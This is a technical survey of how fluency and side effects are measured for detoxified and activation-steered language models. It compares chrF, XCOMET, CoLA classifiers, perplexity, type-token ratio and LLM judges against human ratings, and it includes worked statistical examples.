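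Logacheva and colleagues found the same tendency in single sentences. Automatic and human fluency scores agreed better for systems that deleted or replaced rude words than for systems that paraphrased freely, which people generally rated higher. Deleting a word can leave an obvious gap, like those in the classifier's training examples, while a good paraphraser makes subtler mistakes. Weak correlations are also statistically expected for good systems, because if people accept 92% of a system's sentences as fluent, the classifier has few failures to detect.

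The chrF metric ranked systems better, even though it only measures overlap with a human-written rewrite. Its rank correlation was 0.62 with human fluency ratings and 0.74 with the human joint score. But leaving every toxic sentence unchanged gave a chrF of 0.56, about the same as the best systems' 0.57, so a developer could not use chrF alone.

### Nine languages

chrF did worse in a larger test. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared metrics with human ratings of 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems, in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. Native speakers had rated each rewrite as fluent, partly fluent or not fluent. The 2024 contest that produced the data had used chrF as its fluency score.

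chrF scores for individual outputs had almost no correlation with fluency ratings in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. Removing an insult often means rewording the whole sentence, so even a good rewrite may overlap little with the reference. The Russian result was for system averages, so it doesn't contradict this finding.

The translation metric XCOMET did better than chrF. Correlations for XCOMET and its relatives ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. Protasov and colleagues then compared a compressed version of XCOMET with LLM judges on six systems set aside for testing. XCOMET clearly outperformed the judges only in Amharic and Chinese. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge did best in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian, and a much smaller Llama trained on detoxification ratings did best in English.

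Protasov and colleagues gave XCOMET both the original and the reference to compare with each rewrite, so its score also reflects meaning. Some of its correlation with fluency may arise because rewrites that lose the meaning also tend to be badly written. XCOMET did well enough on both fluency and meaning that the researchers tried multiplying it by a new toxicity score to get a joint score with no separate measure of meaning. This was the best joint score in four languages. A version that kept a separate meaning score was best in the other five, and the contest's original joint score was worst in all nine.

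The original joint score measured toxicity from the rewrite alone. The new toxicity score also uses the toxicity of the source text and the reference, and it agreed better with human ratings in every language except English. Most LLM judges beat it on the newer Russian data, but it beat the two LLM judges that Protasov and colleagues tried on the outputs from the 2022 contest. How a metric compares with others can therefore depend on which systems it is tested on, even when the language and the task are the same.

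Protasov and colleagues did not include a CoLA-type classifier in the comparison. Their best alternatives to LLM judges would be hard to use for most safety interventions, because XCOMET compares a text with an original or a reference, and an open-ended chatbot answer has neither. This may be part of why researchers who steer models use acceptability classifiers, which need only the text.

### A fluency threshold for steered models

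In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) added vectors to the activations of 14 chat models to strengthen or weaken personality traits such as agreeableness. To find how hard they could steer, they increased the strength step by step until the answers were no longer fluent according to a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA. Developers use much the same method to make models safer, although the traits in this study are not safety traits. *CausalDetox* (2026), which intervenes on a model to reduce toxicity, measures fluency with perplexity and an LLM judge instead.

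Blas and colleagues generally count a text as fluent if the classifier scores it at least 0.95. Under their main rules, a search ends if average fluency falls below 95% of the unsteered model's average, or if more than 5% of answers fall below 90% of that average. These relative rules are better for measuring a capability cost than a fixed threshold, because biases shared by both models mostly cancel. For example, answers were limited to 64 tokens, so some probably end mid-sentence, but this should affect the steered and unsteered models about equally.

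Blas and colleagues cite research on style transfer to justify using the classifier. That research offers little support for the specific cut-off of 0.95, since Krishna and colleagues used the classifier for yes-or-no decisions. We also can't read a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that people would find the text fluent, because the training doesn't guarantee this and CoLA's labels matched the students' majority judgment only 87% of the time.

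Blas and colleagues set the stopping rules at the point where they saw fluency start to decline, and they report that the steered answers they read were fluent and coherent. This is some evidence that the rules exclude badly broken text. But we would need to compare the scores with independent human ratings to know how much quality a model can lose before its score crosses the threshold.

Steered text may also fail in ways that CoLA doesn't cover. The unacceptable sentences in CoLA usually contain one small grammatical error, whereas a strongly steered model tends to repeat itself or drift off topic over several sentences. Blas and colleagues describe a steered essay on the film *Finding Nemo* in which the father "is eventually rescued by a fish who is a diver" and later changes his name from Marlin to Martin. The quoted clause is grammatical, so a classifier trained on CoLA would probably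 label it acceptable.

They conclude that steering has negligible effects on fluency, up to the strongest setting they selected. But they chose that setting from those that had passed the fluency rules, so we would expect high scores there and at weaker settings. The search also favors damage that the classifier can't detect, because such damage doesn't stop the strength from increasing. To find out how much of it gets through, people could rate answers from just below the cut-off, just above it, and from the unsteered model, without knowing which were which. If they rated the answers from just below the cut-off as clearly worse than the unsteered ones, the cut-off would be too lenient.

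## Activation steering: perplexity and judged fluency

Blas and colleagues used a fluency classifier to decide how strongly they could steer a model, but steering researchers usually check fluency with perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with an LLM judge's fluency ratings and found no correlation.

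### How steering works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each modify it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at each layer are called activations. Steering changes these activations while the model runs, without changing its trained weights.

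Braun and colleagues steered summaries using vectors, each the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts. Suppose a developer wants to make a model more polite, and the activations at one layer consist of only two numbers. If these average (3, 1) for polite texts and (1, 2) for rude ones, the steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1).

If a token's activations are (2, 2), adding this direction at strength 1 changes them to (4, 1), and the later layers use those values instead. At strength 5 they become (12, −3), which is far from both averages and probably far from anything the later layers received in training.

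The same strength can mean very different things in different models, because activations vary in size. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, therefore sets the strength α as a fraction of the length of the activation vector *h*:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert v,$$

where the direction *v* has length 1. In the two small models that Pletenev steered, typical activation lengths were about 100 and 2,200. Adding a vector of length 50 would be a 50% shift in the first model and a shift of about 2% in the second.

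Stronger steering increases the intended behavior only up to a point. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), automated evaluators scored models steered toward various personas at strengths from 1 to 20. The intended trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened, while coherence fell steadily and approached zero. Braun and colleagues found that steered summaries first contained made-up facts that suited the steering goal, and turned into loops of words associated with that goal only at higher strengths. One explanation, from *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), is that strong steering moves the activations away from those that occur naturally.

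*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses loops to set the steering strength. For each problem in a validation set, it starts at a strength of 15 and lowers it in steps of one until the output no longer repeats itself. It then uses the average of these strengths on a separate test set. This check takes little compute and doesn't need perplexity. But if steered text generally starts to invent facts before it loops, as it did for Braun and colleagues, the strongest setting without loops may already produce invented facts.

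### Perplexity and fluency across 48 averages

Macocco and colleagues studied four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Each came in a base version, which simply continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. The researchers tried five ways of making the models write about a chosen concept, such as carrots:

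- Prompting puts a sentence before the request, for example one telling the model that it specializes in carrots.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on 400 sentences about carrots.
- CAA, a steering method, adds a difference of averages, as in the politeness example.
- ITI trains a classifier to separate activations for texts about carrots from activations for other texts, and steers in the direction that best separates them.
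- Linear AcT rescales and shifts the activations so that, as a group, they resemble those for texts about carrots.

For each of 60 concepts, every combination of model and method generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from generic prompts such as "Tell a story". A separate model, OLMo2-13B, computed the perplexity of the continuations, because steering may distort the steered model's own probabilities. The larger OLMo2-32B rated their fluency 0, 1 or 2.

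The researchers averaged the scores for each of the eight models under each of the five methods and with no method, which gave 48 averages. Across these averages, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. The best predictor of fluency was the *type-token ratio* (the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words), with a correlation of 0.81.

When steering made a base model write about the concept, the text usually became much less fluent, partly because the model kept repeating itself. The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent but mostly ignored the concept.

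Macocco and colleagues give the perplexity of five sample texts. The type-token ratios below come from counting the words in those texts, ignoring capitalization.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
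| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The loop, the only broken text, has the lowest perplexity, and a grammatical question has the highest. Macocco and colleagues also measured how closely each text's meaning matched the word "carrot", and the loop scored higher than the two plain sentences (0.60 versus 0.54). A developer who looked only at these two scores would have preferred the loop on both.

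### Why loops are predictable and original prose is not

If a scoring model gives every token in a text the same probability *p*, the text's perplexity is 1/*p*. After five repetitions of "carrots are carrot", the sixth is easy to predict. If each token in the repeated text has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. A varied sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5.

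Text that starts well and then gets stuck also scores well. With 20 tokens at 0.2 followed by 80 at 0.9, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{20\ln 0.2+80\ln 0.9}{100}\right)\approx 1.50.$$

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly repetition becomes predictable. They fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than the first time, and the average probability kept rising until it levelled off. This also happened with sequences of random words, though the effect was stronger for ordinary sentences. Immediate repetition of a whole sentence is very rare in human writing, at about 0.02% in the Wikipedia articles they checked.

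This may explain why a steered model repeats itself. Steering pushes it toward the same few words at every step, and after a few repetitions, the repetition itself makes those words even more likely. This also explains why scoring the text with a separate model doesn't solve the problem, since that model probably assigns high probability to repeated words too.

Researchers haven't settled where the tendency to repeat comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on the trained network. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier work that traces the tendency to models' learned ability to copy text from their context.

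Original writing raises perplexity. When asked to describe a sound, one model fine-tuned on socks wrote: "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Few readers would have guessed "sock" from the words before it, and a scoring model would also have given it a low probability. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity because their first words have little context. This raises the perplexity scores of instruction-tuned models, whose answers were often short.

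Very low perplexity can therefore indicate poor text, as very high perplexity can. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth et al., 2020) found this pattern in human ratings. 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences that ranged from very improbable to very probable according to GPT-2. Average quality rose with the log-probability of the whole text up to −58 and then fell. In one example, a nonsensical continuation had a log-probability of −229, a reasonable one −86 and a repetitive one −23. If each was 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment, these log-probabilities correspond to perplexities of about 2,070, 18 and 2.2, and the turning point corresponds to about 7.

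A rank correlation can miss a relationship that rises and then falls. Suppose three texts have perplexities of 2, 10 and 1,000 and fluency scores of 0, 2 and 0. The correlation is exactly 0, even though fluency can be predicted perfectly from perplexity. So the result from Macocco and colleagues shows that lower perplexity isn't reliably better, but perplexity could still contain information about fluency.

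### A looping text that passed the filter

The obvious remedy is to treat a large change in perplexity in either direction as a warning. Pletenev tried this in a study of watermarks, which are hidden signals for checking whether a model wrote a text. Pletenev steered the model in a secret direction and looked for traces of the steering in the text. To compare this fairly with a standard watermark, which favors a secret set of tokens, Pletenev needed settings where both left the text about equally fluent. Pletenev set the limit at 1.15 times the unsteered model's perplexity and measured distortion as the absolute logarithm of the perplexity ratio, so that falls counted as well as rises.

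These are the results for steering Qwen3-1.7B toward formal language, with 600 completions at each strength:

| Strength α | Perplexity ratio | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.14 |

At a steering strength of 0.6, about one completion in ten collapsed into text like "The singular and singularly singular singular and singularly singular". Steering still appeared to beat the standard method at this strength, because the watermark was very easy to detect and the perplexity seemed acceptable. By the distortion measure, the text was less damaged at 0.6 than at 0.4, although in Pletenev's reading the text at 0.4 had only become more generic.

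The steered model had scored its own text, so its bias toward formal phrasing might have lowered the perplexity. Pletenev checked this by rescoring the text with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio barely changed, at 1.13, so the problem was in the text, not the choice of scorer.

Average perplexity can stay near normal when two kinds of damage offset each other. Suppose the unsteered model's completions all have a perplexity of 10. After steering, 90% of them have a perplexity of 14.8, and the other 10% are repetitive loops with a perplexity of 1.2. Averaging the logarithms gives an overall perplexity of 11.5, a ratio of 1.15. This average doesn't reveal the loops, which also mask most of the 48% rise in the other completions.

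Pletenev fixed the filter by also rejecting any setting where more than 5% of completions were empty or repetitive (fewer than half of their four-word sequences were unique). The added rule removed two settings for Qwen. For Llama-3.2-1B, it removed none that the perplexity rule hadn't already excluded.

*VISPA* (2026), which steers models toward chosen values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, again a ratio of 1.15, and concludes that steering did minimal damage. The study also measured repetition and gibberish, and those results are better evidence because the perplexity figures would look the same even if a tenth of the outputs had collapsed.

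### How far to trust the type-token ratio

The correlation of 0.81 is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the type-token ratio has limits as a general test of fluency. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough to detect damage subtler than loops in future steering methods. A list of random words would have a ratio near 1, and so would a varied, grammatical paragraph full of false statements. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it allows fair comparisons only between texts of similar length.

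The study's standard of fluency also favored the type-token ratio. Fluency was scored by an LLM judge whose instructions gave repetitive text as an example of what deserves a 0, so a measure of repetition was bound to do well. The judge agreed fairly well with the researchers' own ratings. People dislike repetitive text too, so the instruction isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means that the study compares perplexity and the type-token ratio with another automatic metric, one designed to penalize repetition.

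Combining different models in one correlation may have affected both results. In this invented example, steering raises perplexity and lowers fluency in each of two models:

| Model | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Base, unsteered | 8 | 1.8 |
| Base, steered | 12 | 1.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, unsteered | 20 | 2.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, steered | 25 | 1.9 |

Within each model, perplexity correctly reflects the effect of steering. But the rank correlation across all four rows is 0.6, which wrongly suggests that higher perplexity goes with better text, because the instruction-tuned model has both higher perplexity and higher fluency. In the real study, too, the instruction-tuned models tended to have higher perplexity and nearly perfect fluency ratings. They also used a more varied vocabulary, which could have raised the type-token ratio's correlation. Since a capability cost is a change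 within one model, correlations computed separately for each model would be more informative.

Other studies support measuring repetition, at least for detecting collapse. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered a Qwen model between the values of self-direction and security. The model's repetition score rose from 0.09 to about 0.7 in the two conditions where judged coherence collapsed, and stayed at the unsteered level in the other two.

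A score can also combine repetition with perplexity. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes

$$\text{fluency-diversity rate}=\frac{(\text{Distinct-2})^2}{\ln(\text{perplexity})},$$

where Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. Take a 100-word text that repeats a three-word phrase. It has only 3 distinct pairs out of 99, so with a perplexity of 1.11 it scores about 0.01. Varied prose with a Distinct-2 of 0.95 and a perplexity of 5 scores 0.56, and gibberish with no repeated pairs and a perplexity of 2,000 scores 0.13. The order is right, although original prose with a perplexity of 50 would still score only 0.23, well below plainer writing.

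### Errors that perplexity must miss

In all these cases, perplexity failed on obviously broken text. Veličković and colleagues prove that perplexity can also stay near its best possible value when a model makes a mistake in otherwise correct output.

The theorem concerns a simple copying task, in which a model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must output the same string. The model must be a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, and its method of representing word order must meet a technical condition that most current methods satisfy. At each step, it outputs the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability.

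Now suppose there is an infinite string α such that the model correctly copies the first *N* bits for every *N*, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large *N*, there is a string β of length *N* that the model copies *incorrectly*, even though

$$\ln\big(\text{perplexity on }\beta\big)<-\ln(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon.$$

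Apart from ε, the right-hand side is the highest log-perplexity the model could have on the strings it copies correctly. If it predicts those with complete certainty (γ = 0), its perplexity on the miscopied strings approaches 1 as they get longer.

The proof takes the first *N* bits of α and changes one. Pasten and colleagues (2025) had already proved that such a transformer gives almost the same probabilities for two long prompts that differ in a small enough share of their symbols. So if the string is long enough, the model still writes the original version and gets the changed bit wrong. Perplexity averages over all *N* bits, so one bad term affects it less as *N* grows. If the model gives the changed bit a probability of one in a million and every other bit 0.999, its perplexity is about 1.15 for a string of 100 bits and 1.002 for one of 10,000.

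Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model, with strings of only 0s and strings whose last bit was a 1. As the strings got longer, the model became less likely to copy the final 1, while its perplexities on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy because Gemma sometimes tried to end its answer early.

The theorem shows that such errors must exist under these conditions, but not how common they are or how long the strings have to be for a given model. It also concerns a model's own perplexity on the *correct* answer, whereas steering studies usually measure the perplexity of text the model has written. But perplexity is an average in both cases, so a single wrong dose in a long medical answer would have little effect on it, just as a nearly total ban on a topic barely raised it in Welbl and colleagues' proof.

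They also tested how well perplexity ranks different versions of a model. They trained a small transformer to detect whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment didn't involve steering, but if strong steering also puts a model in conditions unlike its training, perplexity may be least reliable at the strengths where developers most need it.

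### What perplexity can still detect

Perplexity is good at detecting text that has turned into nonsense. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models toward emotions such as calm and hostility. These are four of them, with the perplexity at a low strength and at one ten times as high:

| Model | Text at high strength | Perplexity, low strength | Perplexity, high strength |
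|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | Incoherent | 14.9 | 1,869.8 |
| GPT-2 | Coherent | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | Repetitive | 60.5 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | Coherent | 29.8 | 5.0 |

Perplexity rose at least twelvefold in all four models whose text became incoherent, and did not double in any model whose text was coherent. A fall in perplexity was ambiguous because it occurred with both repetitive and coherent text. Jeong assessed the text by reading it and running a separate emotion classifier on it. The classifier identifies emotions, not coherence, so the line between "coherent" and "repetitive" is somewhat uncertain.

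Repetitive loops don't always lower average perplexity. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, perplexity and repetition both got sharply worse once the steering strength passed the value the researchers had chosen, including when they steered models to be less toxic. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) describe perplexity rising as variety falls when diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text in parallel, are steered equally strongly at every step.

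Perplexity can also agree with fluency ratings when steering is mild. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), ordinary steering raised average perplexity from 2.27 to 2.48 and lowered average fluency from 4.16 to 3.98, so both measures showed a small cost. Correcting for unwanted effects on other values raised perplexity further, to 2.60, but left fluency practically unchanged at 4.00.

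Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. Their correlation gives this little support, since it compared averages for whole models, but the parity experiment supports it for a model's perplexity on familiar material. For text written by a steered model, it is safer to treat only large rises in perplexity as a warning, and to also count how many individual outputs repeat themselves.

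## Activation steering: LLM judges, safety classifiers and multiple-choice tests

Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and fluency, but they measured fluency with an LLM judge, so their conclusion depends on whether the judge agrees with people. At least four studies have checked such judges against human ratings of steered text, mostly with encouraging results. But samples of steered text usually include some collapsed outputs, which are easy to score. A judge can do well on such a sample even if it cannot detect the milder damage that matters most to a developer.

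### Four checks against human raters

AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether steering can make a model include a chosen concept in its answers. An LLM judge gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, relating to the request and being fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five people each scored 30 steered texts to check the judge. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's.

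So the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person would, which is a low standard because individual ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.57, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.75 with one person's ratings, and the judge fell well short of that. The sample was also small. If all five people scored the same 30 texts, the judge's true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.28 to 0.78 given sampling error alone. Yang and colleagues report one correlation for the judge and no separate figure for fluency.

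Macocco and colleagues used a much larger sample of about 1,200 texts, which they divided among themselves and scored without knowing which model or steering method had produced each one. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the request. On 30 texts that they all scored, their kappa with one another averaged 0.82 across the qualities. They followed the same instructions as the judge, so some of the agreement comes from a shared definition of fluency.

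Zhou and colleagues checked an LLM judge on text from four steered diffusion models, using a five-point scale. The judge matched the human consensus on fluency 73% of the time, and most disagreements were in the middle of the scale.

The most recent check, from October 2026, gives the least support for the LLM judge's fluency scores. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) had 23 people score 296 answers to 60 requests. The answers came from a model without steering and from four steering methods, one of them the researchers' own, and the raters didn't know which had produced each answer. For individual answers, the rank correlation between the people's scores and the judge's was 0.55 both for including the concept and for relating to the request, but only 0.19 for fluency.

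### Raw agreement and kappa

These results are hard to compare because the studies use different statistics. Macocco and colleagues publish enough detail to show how much the choice matters:

| Quality | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 84% | 0.78 |
| Fluent | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 85% | 0.62 |
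| Follows the request | 817 | 326 | 45 | 69% | 0.46 |

The judge and the researchers gave the same score slightly more often for fluency than for the concept, and they were rarely two points apart on fluency. Yet kappa is clearly lower for fluency. The reason is the correction for chance. This version of kappa takes the size of a disagreement into account:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average gap between the two scores for a text, and $D_e$ is the average gap we would expect if the judge's scores were shuffled at random among the texts.

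For fluency, $D_o$ is (169 + 2 × 15)/1,188, or about 0.17 points, so a kappa of 0.62 implies that $D_e$ is about 0.44. For the concept, $D_o$ is 0.21 and $D_e$ is about 0.96. Shuffling increases disagreement much less for fluency than for the concept because most texts had the same fluency score, presumably a 2. A judge that gave every text a 2 would also have had high exact agreement on fluency, but its kappa would be 0.

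Zhou and colleagues report 73% exact agreement, which can't be interpreted without knowing how the scores were distributed. If people gave most texts a 2 out of 5, a judge could match them most of the time by always answering 2.

The low kappa for following requests comes mainly from 176 texts that the researchers scored 1 and the judge scored 2. Most of these texts elaborated on the request without fulfilling it. For example, a response to "Explain a belief" began by defining the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one. The judge gave such texts full marks, although its instructions said that merely elaborating on the request deserves a 1. If steering made a model give more of these answers, the judge would miss much of the loss.

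### Does the agreement survive among sound texts?

Suppose a sample has 1,000 texts, of which 100 have collapsed. The judge and the people both give all of those a 0. Each gives a 1 to 10% of the other 900 texts and a 2 to the rest, but they choose which texts get a 1 independently of each other. On average the scores would be:

| | People: 0 | People: 1 | People: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
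| Judge: 1 | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| Judge: 2 | 0 | 81 | 729 |

Exact agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.67, close to the real results for fluency (85% and 0.62). But among the 900 sound texts kappa is exactly 0, because the judge's scores are unrelated to which ones people find awkward. This is another form of the outlier effect from translation research.

The overall kappa reported by Macocco and colleagues can't rule out a judge this poor, though the example doesn't show that theirs was. They drew their sample from every combination of model, method and concept, including those where steering had produced loops. None of the four studies' figures above is for sound text alone.

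Xenos and colleagues come closest. They ran each method at its best settings, which should exclude most collapsed text, and people gave 77% of the answers the highest fluency score. This is also the study in which the judge and people agreed least about fluency.

They attribute the low correlation mainly to the judge being stricter. It gave a 1 to 175 of the 296 answers, and its scores averaged 0.33 points below the human ones. This probably explains only part of the result. The judge gave a 2 to at most 41% of answers, while people gave a 2 to 77%. If the judge had ranked the answers exactly as people did and only set a higher bar for a 2, the correlation, looking only at whether each answer got a 2, would be up to 0.45, more than twice the 0.19 they found.

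Noise in the human ratings is another likely cause. Only 94 answers had more than one rater, and two people gave those answers the same fluency score 71% of the time. If 77% of scores are 2s, two people scoring at random would agree about 62 to 65% of the time. Xenos and colleagues report agreement of 0.78, but they use Gwet's AC2, a statistic that assumes less chance agreement when most scores are the same. By the usual correction for chance, the raters hardly agreed on which answers were less fluent, so no judge could have matched them well.

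The instructions also differed. Human raters were told to ignore lists, headings and other formatting, because raters tend to mark these down as bad writing. The judge's instructions had no such rule, so the judge may have taken points off for formatting.

The judge and the people did rank the five conditions in the same order on a score that combined all three qualities. This is good evidence that the judge can identify the method with the best overall result. It is weaker evidence that the judge can assess fluency, because an answer without the concept gets a combined score of 0, and the conditions differed greatly in how often they included the concept.

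The human ratings show a cost. Xenos and colleagues write that their method has no severe effect on quality, but people rated the unsteered answer as more fluent on 33% of the requests and more relevant on 41%. A developer looking only at the combined score would see an improvement, because the gain from including the concept outweighed these losses.

Zhou and colleagues' comparisons between methods often fall in the middle of the scale, although they argue that disagreements there matter little because they used the judge mainly to reject very bad text. One of their models averaged 2.32 out of 5 for fluency without steering and between 2.06 and 2.15 under their three main steering schedules. For single texts, the judge was least reliable on differences that small. Averaging over 200 texts helps, as it did in the translation contests, but only if the judge's errors don't change with steering.

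A better check would be to collect answers to the same requests from an unsteered and a mildly steered model, remove any that had collapsed, and have several people compare each pair. We could then measure how often the judge agrees with them on which answer is better, or that neither is.

Macocco and colleagues checked the fluency judge on models steered to write about things like carrots and socks, but not on the models they steered to be less toxic. For those, they checked only the toxicity scores, on 200 texts. The judge often returned no score for whether the detoxified models followed requests, because its own safety training interfered. If that happens more often for the original model's toxic answers, the judge scores different kinds of answers before and after the intervention.

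### SteerScope

Even a perfect fluency judge would measure only one kind of cost. SteerScope, the evaluation suite that Yang and colleagues introduce, has 15 metrics. One measures whether the steering works, by scoring how well answers include the chosen concept. Three measure how the effect depends on the language of the prompt and on the training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

- An LLM judge scores fluency and relevance to the request.
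- Tests with answer keys or fixed rules cover general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, following precise instructions, and two kinds of social bias.
- A second LLM judge measures how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues measure each side effect by subtracting the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and dividing by the range of the scale, so a positive number is a loss. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven side effects, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

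They compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the methods used activation steering, and the rest changed the model's weights or asked for the concept in the prompt. Their main result is that no steering method included the concept better than prompting did without having larger side effects. The strongest steering methods did include it better. For example, A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, with a composite cost of 0.12.

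The result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and prompting remained unbeaten on both counts for the larger model in 99.9% of them. With weightings dominated by a few metrics, the figure was 92%.

A composite can still hide serious damage. If a model lost half its score in mathematics and nothing else changed, the composite would be about 0.05 (0.5/11). The ranking of methods also varied by side effect, especially with the smaller model. The refusal rate on harmless requests was often unrelated to the other losses, and some methods slightly improved MMLU scores at low strength, which would offset part of a loss elsewhere.

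The fluency and relevance scores for the smaller model show how much a single metric can miss. The scores are given as losses on the scale from 0 to 2. DiffMean steers with a difference of averages, as in the politeness example. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
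|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A-PSR's English answers were well written but often drifted from the request, so measuring fluency alone would make it look nearly harmless. Some drift is unavoidable when a model has to mention an unrelated concept, though prompting caused much less. DiffMean's losses more than doubled outside English, so an English test would have badly understated them. That comparison assumes the judge is about as accurate in the other languages. The human check that Yang and colleagues cite for their judge comes from AxBench and doesn't establish this.

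### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges are known to be biased by things that steering often changes, so their biases may not cancel out in a comparison of the steered and unsteered models.

The most familiar bias is toward length. If steering makes a model's answers shorter, a judge with the preference for long answers that Oliva and colleagues describe will exaggerate the loss. SteerScope limits the answers its fluency judge sees to 128 tokens, which keeps differences in length small but prevents the judge from detecting whether a long answer becomes incoherent near the end.

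In *Blind to the Human Touch*, the judges of summaries appeared to prefer LLM prose. This may matter here too, since steering pushes a model away from its usual way of writing.

LLM judges can also be biased toward their own output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The models preferred their own output to better human work. Some of them were among the strongest available, so using a newer judge doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias.

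The finding concerns professional tasks, and nobody seems to have measured the effect's size for steered text. But if a model judges its own steered and unsteered answers, the unsteered ones are probably more recognizable as its own, so it may overstate the damage from steering. Macocco and colleagues avoided this by choosing a judge that was not among the models they steered. Xenos and colleagues used a Qwen model to judge three steered models, one of which was also a Qwen. This could have affected their results for that model, although the judge was an earlier and larger version.

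The wording of the judge's instructions also affects how well its scores agree with people's. AxBench asks the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score. Macocco and colleagues got better agreement by asking for the score first, which also reduced the tokens per judgment from about 150 to 10. A human check of one combination of judge and instructions is therefore only weak evidence about another combination.

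### Safety classifiers on collapsed output

The benefit of a safety intervention is usually measured with a safety classifier, and collapsed output can make that measurement badly wrong. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, studied this in models whose internal features they had altered in ways that affect refusals. (A sparse feature is a direction in a model's activations that is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept.)

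Under the strongest intervention, only 31% of outputs passed an automatic coherence check based on length, word variety, share of letters and repeated phrases. In a small audit, one annotator read 30 of the outputs that had failed the check but that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, had labelled unsafe. All 30 were degenerate text with no meaningful harmful content. The annotator also read 30 outputs from a milder intervention that had passed the check and been labelled unsafe, and 25 of those were harmful.

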